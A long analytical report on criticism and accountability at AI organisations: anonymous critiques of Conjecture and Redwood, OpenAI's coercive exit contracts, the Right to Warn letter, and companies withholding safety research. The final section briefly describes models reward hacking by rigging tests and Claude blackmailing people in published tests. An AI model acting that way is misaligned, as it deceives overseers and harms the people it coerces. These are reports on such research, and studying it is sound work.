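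Another commenter asked how funders were supposed to choose, given that anyone can claim to be pursuing a long shot. Funders would need other evidence, such as the leaders' past achievements or how the team responded to failure. The first commenter thought Conjecture had responded well to failure, while Omega knew of no major earlier advances by its key staff. The long-shot defence is reasonable for a handful of people in their first year, but less convincing for a company that hired so many people before it had found an idea worth expanding.

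Omega also doubted that Conjecture had a plan for balancing profit and safety. As they understood it, the founders held most of the votes and venture capitalists owned about a third of the company. Conjecture had released a transcription tool, Verbalize, which already had several competitors. If one of its products succeeded, a rival with better models could copy it. Conjecture would then have to train more powerful models itself or buy access to a rival's, and either would add to the race it wanted to slow. Omega suggested "springing governance", in which the founders' votes would pass to an independent board once the company reached a certain value.

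Omega's argument was about incentives and did not show that investors had pushed Conjecture into anything. But Conjecture's reply did not set out a plan for handling investor pressure. It argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were the real source of the danger because they were choosing to build superintelligence. Even if that is right, a safety startup still has to explain what it will do when its investors want a return.

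The most serious charge concerned Leahy's trustworthiness, and the evidence for it was mixed. Some of it was public. In 2019, as an undergraduate, Leahy said he had replicated GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. On a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, his version scored 43.79, compared with 18.34 for OpenAI's full-sized model and 29.41 for its smallest. Leahy later admitted publicly that he had made basic mistakes, including letting training data mix with test data. Omega acknowledged that the project was still impressive for a student. A mistake that Leahy made as a student and then corrected is also weak evidence about his trustworthiness as a chief executive four years later.

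Omega also complained that Leahy kept changing his mind about releasing models. Leahy delayed releasing his largest GPT-2 copy, then argued for open release at EleutherAI, an open-source research group he had helped to found, and then adopted one of the strictest secrecy policies in the field. Changing your mind is not dishonest, but this record gives some reason to doubt that the secrecy would have lasted if investors had wanted something else.

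The more damaging accusations came from people Omega would not name. They said Conjecture emphasised products to investors and safety to charitable funders, and exaggerated its standing in the field to governments. Omega could not give details without exposing its sources, and conceded that this made it hard for Conjecture to respond.

The commenter who had defended long-shot research asked current and former staff about the investors and heard the opposite, that Leahy had been very direct with them about wanting to reduce catastrophic risks. Omega replied that their sources had spoken either to investors or to Conjecture leaders involved in the negotiations, and that the company might have been more open with some investors than with others. Nobody produced a pitch document or an investor willing to speak publicly. The commenter concluded that they could not tell who was right, and other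 readers cannot tell either.

Omega's claim that Conjecture reacted defensively to criticism also rested largely on private conversations, but readers could judge Conjecture's reply for themselves. Conjecture called the draft "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to answer it point by point. It said most of the content came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, and about fifteen people who helped distribute its money. It offered to publish those discussions if the other participants agreed, and to debate Omega.

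Omega denied relying on the discussions. They said more than 90 per cent of the post came from public information and their own views, formed partly in conversation with Conjecture and others. That figure is of limited use because it combines facts readers could check with impressions they couldn't. Omega turned down the debate for lack of time.

Before publishing, Omega softened the tone, made it clearer that Leahy had admitted his mistakes, and removed a reference to a private conversation and some figures about growth plans. Within days of publication, they revised their advice to jobseekers to recommend most other safety organisations above Conjecture and describe the sort of person who might still do well there. The commenter who had objected to the original advice came to think that it was appropriate but badly worded.

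### Redwood's output and its funder

Redwood took its critique better than Conjecture did. Nate Thomas, then its chief executive, thanked Omega and agreed that the organisation was producing research too slowly. He thought its most important mistake was growing too quickly, and disclosed that Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had warned him about this several times. Readers can give these admissions weight without knowing who Omega were.

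Omega found that Redwood had placed only two papers at conferences and had never written up a significant part of its research. Omega believed that Redwood mainly wanted to save its researchers' time, and saw no sign of the concern about danger behind MIRI's and Conjecture's secrecy. It estimated that writing up takes only 10 to 20 per cent of the effort of a project, and argued that research worth doing is usually worth sharing. Some of Omega's reviewers had seen unpublished work and thought it generally worse than the published work, but outsiders cannot check that.

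In its first big project, Redwood tried to train a language model never to continue a story with somebody getting hurt. The researchers searched for examples that fooled the system and trained it on them. They wrote afterwards that they had fallen well short. Omega called the failure "wholly unsurprising", because hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade failing at similar problems.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who advised Redwood, replied that people can tell such a story about any ambitious project once it has failed. He thought Redwood had picked a good problem but should have noticed sooner that its methods were not working. He also said the team had lost some time because it was unfamiliar with earlier research, which partly supports Omega's criticism. Thomas maintained that the team had reviewed the literature and consulted experts. Omega then rewrote the passage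 to clarify that they did not object to the choice of problem.

The cost comparisons needed more correction. Redwood had received about $21 million, but a third of it went on Constellation, a large shared office that Redwood ran for other organisations as well. Omega made this clearer after readers questioned the figures. Omega had also written that Redwood received far more than any other nonprofit laboratory that Open Philanthropy funded, but a reader pointed out that OpenAI had received $30 million in 2017, when it was still a nonprofit. Surprisingly for a critic of AI organisations, the Omega author who replied had not known that OpenAI was ever a nonprofit.

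Omega also doubted that Open Philanthropy could judge Redwood impartially. One of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board, and another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grant-maker. Two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with another of its grant-makers. Many Open Philanthropy staff worked at Constellation, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space.

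One commenter replied that funders often take board seats and that this is responsible. That is a fair defence of the board seat, which at least lets a funder ask questions, but not of the personal relationships. Omega did not establish that the grant-makers concerned had any say over Redwood's funding, and Thomas did not mention the ties in his reply. The warnings he described suggest that Open Philanthropy was paying attention, although the warnings did not stop the expansion.

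### Complaints from Redwood's staff

Omega based their criticism of Redwood's workplace on conversations with current and former staff and with people who used Constellation. They had heard of several people who lost their jobs, sometimes with little warning, after a personal crisis or a conflict at work made them temporarily less productive. They also reported that burnout was common and that some people worked on trial for months, in one case four, without knowing whether they would get a permanent job. According to Omega, some leaders did not see burnout and rapid turnover as significant problems. Redwood told Omega privately that it disagreed with a related claim, that its leaders did not see work culture or diversity as a priority.

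Two commenters described bad experiences with Redwood. One learned from an automated email that their short contract had ended, and got no answer when they asked Redwood staff about it. After speaking to Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, this person attributed what happened to poor communication. The other, who was anonymous, said they had an awful time at Redwood, mainly for the reasons Omega had given. The forum's moderators reminded readers that anyone can create an anonymous account and that nobody had corroborated this commenter's claims.

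Thomas regretted that rapid growth had contributed to some people's "unexpectedly bad experience", and admitted the leaders had lacked management experience. He did not address the dismissals specifically. Omega had heard that Redwood was introducing two months' notice or feedback before dismissing people, which suggests the leaders recognised a problem.

The complaints about Constellation were vaguer. More than ten people told Omega that they felt pressure to conform or defer to others there. Between five and ten felt that people saw them more as potential dates than as colleagues, both in the office and outside it. A commenter objected that every organisation puts some social pressure on its members, so the first complaint could describe something bad or completely normal. Omega agreed that it was hard to judge and edited the passage. They also removed a complaint about flirting after learning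 that the flirting had not happened at Constellation. A woman at the evaluator that became METR wrote that she felt very comfortable in the office, but acknowledged that she was close to people at Redwood and might not notice things that bothered others.

### The argument over anonymity

Some readers objected to the critiques being anonymous. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a response on the same forum, accepted that anonymity can be useful for whistleblowing, but appealed to a "right to face one's accuser". It called on Omega to disclose their funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. An anonymous critic who tells donors to stop giving and jobseekers to stay away could be working for a competitor.

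Omega had reasons to stay anonymous. Redwood ran an office where several other safety organisations worked, and Conjecture handled money and legal matters in London for two programmes that trained new researchers. Omega worried that people who wanted a place on those programmes might be reluctant to criticise Conjecture.

Omega's anonymous authors answered comments at length and changed their posts when readers caught mistakes, but readers could not ask who employed them or check whether they had been right about other organisations. This matters a great deal when the authors pass on what anonymous sources told them, though hardly at all when the evidence is a list of publications. A newspaper that quotes an unnamed source risks its own reputation, but Omega had very little reputation to lose. Someone both sides trusted could have confirmed privately who the authors were and whether their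 sources existed.

In *Omega's Shortform*, the non-technical author regretted not explaining why they were writing the series. The author had taken the criticism hard, and suspected that commenters would have worded their comments differently if they had known who they were addressing. One person who replied disagreed strongly with both critiques but still wanted more people to examine safety organisations, especially after the collapse of FTX. This reader thought the evidence about Leahy's character was probably the most important part of the Conjecture post. Another reader found that post too personal and did not think ordinary forum users could judge such matters. Omega had promised to write about Anthropic next but took a break, and a reader later regretted that the series had not continued.

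### Conjecture and Redwood since 2023

Omega's advice on funding or joining Conjecture has been out of date since the company announced its wind-down in March 2026. Conjecture's published secrecy policy has no rule for what happens to secret projects if the company closes, so outsiders may never learn whether those projects were worth keeping secret.

Redwood has changed a good deal. It now specialises in AI control, and it took part in the 2026 outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Shlegeris and Greenblatt discussed the organisation's history in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, and Shlegeris was glad to have it on the public record. Omega's assessment of Redwood's research covered projects that came before most of this work, and their reports of burnout and sudden dismissals are not evidence of how Redwood treats its staff today.

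## Loyalty, pressure and exit agreements at OpenAI

In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao published a profile of OpenAI in *MIT Technology Review*. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to share its research, code and patents. Hao spent three days at its office and interviewed nearly three dozen people, including current and former employees, collaborators and outside experts. She reported that OpenAI behaved differently in private from how it presented itself in public, and that fierce competitiveness and a growing need for money had weakened its commitment to openness. She also described a company preoccupied with secrecy, its image and the loyalty of its staff.

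Many of Hao's sources would speak only anonymously, either because OpenAI had not authorised them to talk or because they feared retaliation, according to a passage quoted in *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*. Unlike Omega, Hao signed her work and had a magazine's reputation to protect, but readers still could not tell how many of the people she interviewed were unhappy. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) described her as portraying a company buckling under its own ambition, but outsiders cannot test that impression.

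Four years later, leaked contracts gave much firmer evidence that OpenAI pressured people who might criticise it. In 2019 it had set up a for-profit arm, which let it attract investors and pay staff partly in equity. From then on, many people who left had valuable equity that OpenAI could threaten to take away.

### What departing staff had to sign

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI was asking people who left to promise never to criticise it. According to an extract from her report posted by Willison, those who refused, or later broke the promise, could lose equity that was probably worth millions of dollars. Anyone can now check most of this against the leaked exit papers that OpenAI (2024) prepared for one employee, a letter and a 25-clause contract called a General Release.

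OpenAI gave its staff "units", which work much like shares and vest over time, meaning employees gradually earn the right to keep them. Most people would think of vested units as pay they have already received, but the letter told the employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. Companies often pay departing staff extra for the promises in such a release, but clause 1 lists only those same vested units as what the employee would get for signing. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer had told Vox the threat was "egregious and unusual".

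In Clause 14, the non-disparagement clause, the employee agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements to anybody in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise also protected OpenAI's officers, directors and investors. It had no end date and no exception for true criticism. The same clause banned interfering with OpenAI's relationships with its current or prospective employees, suppliers and investors, so a former employee might have wondered whether they could advise a friend not to take a job there. There were exceptions for court orders and for rights that people cannot legally sign away, such as the right to organise with colleagues over working conditions.

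Under clause 10, the employee had to keep the terms secret "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser and their immediate family, but would be liable if any of them revealed the terms. Piper understood this to mean that even acknowledging the agreement was a violation. The clause covers the agreement's terms and not its existence, but few people would have risked their savings by relying on that distinction.

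This secrecy caused much of the harm, because outsiders could not tell whose silence OpenAI had bought. Campaigners compiled a list of former staff and found at least twelve working on AI policy and six on safety evaluations. Some of them may never have signed an agreement, but a government that hired one for advice on OpenAI could not have found out whether that person had signed, because anyone who had was not supposed to say so.

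Under Clause 11, if OpenAI could prove a breach, it could recover the equity and its legal fees, and could also claim damages. Former employees who signed could therefore still lose their equity for as long as the promise lasted. Clause 20 sent most disputes to private arbitration, where the loser would normally pay the winner's legal fees.

The deadlines added to the pressure. The letter allowed 60 days, but clause 24 voided the release unless the employee signed it within seven days. In messages Piper obtained, an OpenAI representative discouraged a departing employee from taking time to consult a lawyer, although the company extended the deadline when people pushed back. Clause 9 nevertheless required the employee to confirm that they were signing voluntarily and without duress.

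Companies routinely ask departing staff to give up legal claims, and a lawyer who drafts such agreements argued that much of OpenAI's paperwork was close to standard practice. But the same lawyer thought the seven-day deadline was highly unusual and unacceptable.

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned two years later and refused to sign the exit agreement. Time put the equity he risked losing by refusing at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

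Although Kokotajlo had risked losing his equity, he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. He remained free to say what he thought of OpenAI, as long as he did not reveal its secrets. He eventually kept the equity, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

### What OpenAI's leaders said they knew

The day after Piper's first report, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He said he "did not know this was happening" and that he should have known. He called it one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed while running the company, and invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him.

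A few days later Piper published documents that made this harder to believe. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that handled staff equity. According to Business Insider, these papers gave OpenAI almost arbitrary power over that equity. The leaked exit letter has the names of Diane Yoon, then in charge of personnel, and Jason Kwon, then general counsel. The release was for Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, to sign. OpenAI said it had noticed the problem in February 2024 and begun to update its paperwork in April, but Piper found the old language in a document dated 29 April. Gizmodo said the leaks suggested that Altman did know.

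The documents do not quite prove that, because chief executives sign many documents and Altman may not have read these closely or known how his staff were using them. But he had every opportunity to find out. One critic also asked why Altman thought so many people had agreed never to criticise OpenAI if they got nothing in return. That is a good question for any leader who knew about the promise but not the threat. The documents are stronger evidence against the company than against Altman personally, since the people who ran its exit process plainly knew what was in the letter.

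Altman and other executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms and would remove them from its standard paperwork. In a statement quoted by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI said it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only now.

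The release covered most former employees but not all, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted. OpenAI left out agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. These agreements probably applied mainly to senior people.

The legal force of OpenAI's email was also unclear. Clause 19 of the leaked release says that the parties can change the agreement only in a document they both sign, and OpenAI had only sent an email. It told some people that it did "not intend" to enforce the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. One former employee, who had left before staff received equity, found that the email lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning it, and had to ask for permission to tell anyone that the ban on criticism had been lifted.

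Piper was satisfied that the release was real. She had already been in touch with about half a dozen former employees, who all later told her they had been released, and many others confirmed the same. People who had signed before 2019 did not always get an email, but they could be released if they asked.

The memo did not mention OpenAI's other source of leverage, its control over who could sell shares. Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so OpenAI occasionally arranged "tender offers", in which investors bought shares from staff. According to Piper's documents, when some people objected to the exit terms, OpenAI warned that it could leave them out of future sales, which would make their equity worth little, at least for a long time.

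### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

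The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have strong financial reasons not to share it. Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking out. Ordinary whistleblower protections offered little help because they focus on illegal conduct. If a company released a model that a researcher thought needed another month of testing, for instance, the release might be dangerous but legal.

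They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and should not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. Current and former staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies should support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns publicly, provided that they protect trade secrets.
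4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

The fourth request is the most demanding, because it would sometimes protect people who broke a confidentiality agreement. The signatories limited it by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists, and should never release more confidential material than necessary. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, and a company and a frustrated employee would probably disagree about both.

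In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the journalist Casey Newton was sympathetic but complained that the group offered few details. The only specific allegation he found in the accompanying *New York Times* article was Kokotajlo's remark that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Newton thought that people who sign such letters often fail to connect their general fears to actual products and decisions, or to explain what safe development would look like.

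He also suggested that the signatories' agreements might forbid them to say more. This is plausible, since OpenAI had dropped most of its non-disparagement terms but not its confidentiality agreements. It also makes the lack of detail hard to interpret, because the signatories would have written a vague letter whether they had serious evidence they were legally bound to keep secret or only a general sense of unease. Still, someone could reasonably make the four requests without evidence of any particular scandal.

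OpenAI told the *Times* that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and would keep talking to governments and civil society. It had also set up an anonymous hotline for staff. The hotline partly meets the signatories' second request, but they also wanted people to be able to reach regulators and an independent body.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

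Later that summer, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July 2024 urging the SEC to enforce its rules against contracts that discourage people from approaching regulators. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, makes the stronger claim that the contracts blocked employees from raising concerns with federal regulators.

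The leaked release only partly supports the whistleblowers' complaint. Clauses 5 and 20 expressly allow former employees to file complaints with government agencies, give them information and take part in their investigations. But employees had to give up any money that might result. The SEC pays some whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, which may be the main financial reason for someone to risk a career by coming forward. Under clause 6, employees also gave up claims over whistleblowing and retaliation, as far as the law allowed. These terms made going to a regulator less attractive. The whistleblowers also complained about OpenAI's employment and confidentiality agreements, which may have been stricter.

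On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator with a long interest in whistleblowers, wrote to Altman about the complaint. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. His letter shows that a senior politician took the allegations seriously, but it is not independent evidence for them because it draws on the whistleblowers' letter and newspaper reports.

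### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic had presented itself as the more careful company, so its agreements attracted attention the same summer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. Nanda then confirmed that he had signed one when he left in mid-2022, after six months at the company. He received cash in return and had no equity for Anthropic to threaten. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered declining the deal.

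Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had never tied such promises to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June because their routine use conflicted with its mission. He said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

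McCandlish also expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this false, because the agreements he had seen explicitly forbade it, and a former employee said theirs did too. In a further reply, collected in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not claiming that it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, only that people could now mention theirs even if a secrecy clause had once forbidden it. This was an oddly indirect way to admit that Anthropic had offered such agreements, which Nanda had already confirmed under his own name.

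Anthropic's terms were much less coercive than OpenAI's. Someone who refused to sign lost a payment they had not yet earned, typically a few weeks' or months' salary, whereas at OpenAI they might have lost most of their wealth. Startup lawyers include both clauses in their standard templates, so Anthropic may have copied them without much thought. But at both companies, the secrecy kept outsiders from knowing that a former employee had promised not to criticise. Anthropic did not disclose its agreements in May, when OpenAI's were in the news, and explained them only after Habryka raised the matter.

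Anthropic released Nanda from both the promise and the requirement to keep it secret when he asked. For others, the public exception covered only safety concerns, and it was unclear whether they could safely criticise, for example, how Anthropic treated its staff.

### Pressure at work

The contracts are unusually good evidence because anyone can read them, whereas most of what the public knows about daily life at frontier AI companies comes from people talking to reporters.

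In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's safety team had rushed through tests meant to stop GPT-4o from causing catastrophic harm, so that the company could meet its self-imposed May launch date. According to Grassley's letter, employees told the paper that OpenAI had "squeezed" the process. Accounts from several insiders are better evidence than one, but Grassley's summary does not give the number of days the tests took or identify a danger that longer testing would have caught. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing when each test began and ended.

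Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team working on how to control AI much more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that by August, nearly half of the employees who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Kokotajlo is a former employee who had lost confidence in the company's leaders, and his estimate is not an official headcount. Even if it is accurate, it does not show that those who left were overworked or afraid, because people change jobs for many reasons.

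A former OpenAI employee who later worked at METR thought that other things discouraged criticism more than the exit agreement did. This person had signed the agreement but could not recall ever worrying about losing money, and had assumed that it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. By this account, confidentiality agreements ruled out anything based on what staff had seen inside. Companies could also become less keen to collaborate, enforce their rules more strictly against a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. Many researchers also wanted to be neutral experts, not campaigners. If this account is right, removing the non-disparagement clauses solved only a small part of the problem. It is one person's view, but the writer had to deal with the companies professionally and so had good reason to think about it.

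More recent reports add documents and testimony but focus mostly on OpenAI's leaders. In June 2025 Fortune (2025) covered the "OpenAI Files", a compilation of concerns about the company's leadership and its approach to safety. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation based on memos compiled by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes Dario Amodei took while at OpenAI. According to Tech Brew, the magazine alleged that Altman repeatedly gave low priority to safety commitments he had publicly championed, and that OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams. Notes written at the time are better evidence than memories, but Sutskever had backed the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor. The memos and notes also describe the company before the two men left, so they are weak evidence about working there in 2026.

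None of these reports measured working hours or burnout. An outside body could measure them through an anonymous survey, with a published response rate and a comparison group at other technology companies. Without such a survey, the accounts show that some people felt rushed or afraid to speak, but not how common this was or whether frontier companies are worse than other ambitious employers.

Some former staff do speak freely. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, and by the next morning he was telling former colleagues on X that the leading AI companies were overvalued and that they should sell their shares if they could. *I'm just stuck* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ho held about $700,000 of OpenAI stock that he could not sell until some time after the company went public, so he was arguing against his own interests. This would have been bold under the old exit terms.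 But Ho was criticising the companies' valuations, not the safety of their models, and he was starting a business through which he hoped to sell them data. He suspected that most of his former colleagues went to work and tried not to think too hard about their shares.

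## Safety research and models that companies keep inside

Exit agreements and career worries discourage staff from describing what they have seen at AI companies. The companies also choose not to publish some of their staff's safety research. The public knows about this mostly from anonymous sources in the press, along with a few researchers who have described their experience by name. Nobody outside the companies knows how much unpublished work there is, or how much of it matters.

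### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, which had a long tradition of open research, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Some papers had to wait six months, and researchers needed several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, as The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) noted.

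They said the motive was mainly commercial. Managers held back papers that gave away sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, or that compared it unfavourably with competitors (ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* has the fullest summary). Managers also blocked some papers about weaknesses in other companies' models to avoid looking hostile. One researcher called a ban on publishing a "career killer", and some people left because of the rules.

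Suppose DeepMind runs ten tests of whether Gemini and a rival model refuse dangerous requests, and Gemini does worse on four of them. If managers release only the other six results, every published number is accurate but readers still get a false impression. Holding back papers about a rival's weaknesses is easier to defend, since attackers could exploit a weakness before the rival fixes it. But security researchers usually handle this risk by warning the company privately and publishing later. A wish not to look hostile, by contrast, could justify never publishing.

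DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing AI research but had to balance this against its strategic and competitive interests. It acknowledged that the policy had changed, so the general report is solid. The claims about why managers blocked particular papers are less certain because they rest on researchers' accounts, and some of those researchers had good reason to be annoyed.

It is also unclear from the reports how many of the papers were about safety. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian AI startup, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, so readily under the new rules. Holding back such a program would be a loss to medicine, but it has little to do with keeping AI under control.

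### Conflicting accounts from OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that many people there were working on safety, mostly on practical dangers such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons. He said most of this work was unpublished and that OpenAI "really should do more to get it out there".

His remark prompted other current and former employees to describe their own experience. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum essay by a participant in a training programme for AI safety researchers, collects several of these accounts. Leo Gao, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the company published most of its research on risks to human survival. Gao thought the unpublished work was mostly practical, and that OpenAI did little research on these risks to begin with. Steven Adler, who had left the company, said he had met resistance on several projects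 when he tried to publish research that drew attention to such risks.

These accounts conflict less than they seem. Gao admitted to being unusually willing to ignore incentives, and had heard from people Gao trusted that OpenAI probably had blocked others from publishing. One anonymous former employee told the essay's writer that the team working on how to control very powerful AI had mostly been free to publish, but OpenAI has since disbanded that team. Another, a policy researcher, said approval had become harder to get over the years, especially for papers that described a problem without offering a solution.

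Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, gave publication limits as one of his reasons for leaving OpenAI in October 2024. He had worked there for six years and led a team that advised on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He had helped write several versions of the company's publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable, but they had "become too much" for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and felt he had done much of what he had set out to do at OpenAI.

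This is good evidence because Brundage signed it, knew the rules well and was not especially hostile to the company. He still thought that most people who could work at OpenAI should. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported him as saying that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish, which is slightly stronger than what he wrote. OpenAI's spokesperson told Meyer that independent research would let Brundage have an impact "on a wider scale", a gracious reply that did not address his complaint about publishing. The company also offered him funding and early access to its models, but he had not yet decided whether accepting would compromise his independence.

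### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In 2025 a similar argument broke out over OpenAI's research on jobs and the economy, which is not safety research in the narrow sense but can produce findings an AI company would rather not publicise. Four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, according to an extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

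One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reported that, in a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". He then joined METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

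Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it was releasing AI as well as studying it. He wanted the company to build solutions, not only raise problems, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's track record on AI safety stinks*. OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander denied that the company was suppressing research and said it had widened the team's work since hiring its first chief economist in 2024.

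Kwon's position is close to what the anonymous policy researcher complained about, though it sounds responsible. A company that wants a solution to every problem it publishes will tend to delay its worst findings, because the worst problems are often the ones nobody yet knows how to solve. It would be better to publish the problem so that other people can look for solutions too.

OpenAI has kept publishing on jobs. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warned against both overstating the immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. In 2026 the company's economists estimated that 18 per cent of American jobs were at relatively higher risk of disappearing in the near term. Even among those, they thought reorganisation or expansion more likely than outright losses, according to Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*. The subject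 is therefore not off limits, but the conclusion was fairly reassuring, so OpenAI might well have published it even if WIRED's sources were right.

### What Anthropic's researchers say

Two anonymous Anthropic employees have described more freedom to publish. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that one, a prominent member of the technical staff, said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. In 2025 the other, a senior researcher, said that staff were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it.

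Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, has said that the company decides case by case what to release, weighing the benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI, and sends difficult cases to a formal review. He thought it would be irresponsible to explain in detail what Anthropic considers safe to publish. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said on a podcast that "we publish our safety research". Critics say they cannot find a written commitment to do so.

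Anthropic regularly published technical work on its *Alignment Science Blog* into 2026, including a finding that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Anthropic builds AI agents and has little commercial reason to publicise that result, so its publication is some evidence that the company releases awkward findings, though not that it releases all of them.

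### The argument about "safety hoarding"

*On closed-door AI safety research* uses the term "safety hoarding" for a company's decision to keep important safety research private for commercial reasons. The essay is about the incentives of executives, lawyers and communications staff, and it avoids blaming the researchers.

A safety discovery can be worth money. Language models sometimes "reward hack", which means they score well without doing the task, for example by rigging the tests meant to check their code. A company that learned to prevent this would have a more reliable product, but publishing the method would give its rivals the same improvement for free. Keeping methods secret could also help the company comply sooner than its competitors if governments tightened the rules. It might even hold back a good result until the public cared more about AI risk and would give it more credit.

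Companies may also keep safety research private to avoid embarrassment. If researchers find a safeguard that works but costs too much to run, publishing it invites people to ask why the company does not use it. If they find a danger with no remedy, publishing it brings the company bad headlines and no benefit. One commenter on the essay thought this had already happened to Anthropic, which published tests in which its model Claude blackmailed people, after which news articles vilified Claude.

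Companies can also have many innocent reasons for not publishing safety research. Writing a good paper takes time, and staff may be busy fixing the next product. Companies often want to apply a result themselves before they explain it to others. A lot of safety work consists of small engineering improvements that nobody thinks are worth a paper, though together they may matter. Publishing some results would help people misuse a model or build more powerful ones, which is the information-hazard argument that MIRI made. A stranger worry is that future models, which companies train on text from the internet, could learn bad behaviour from published descriptions of AI behaving badly.

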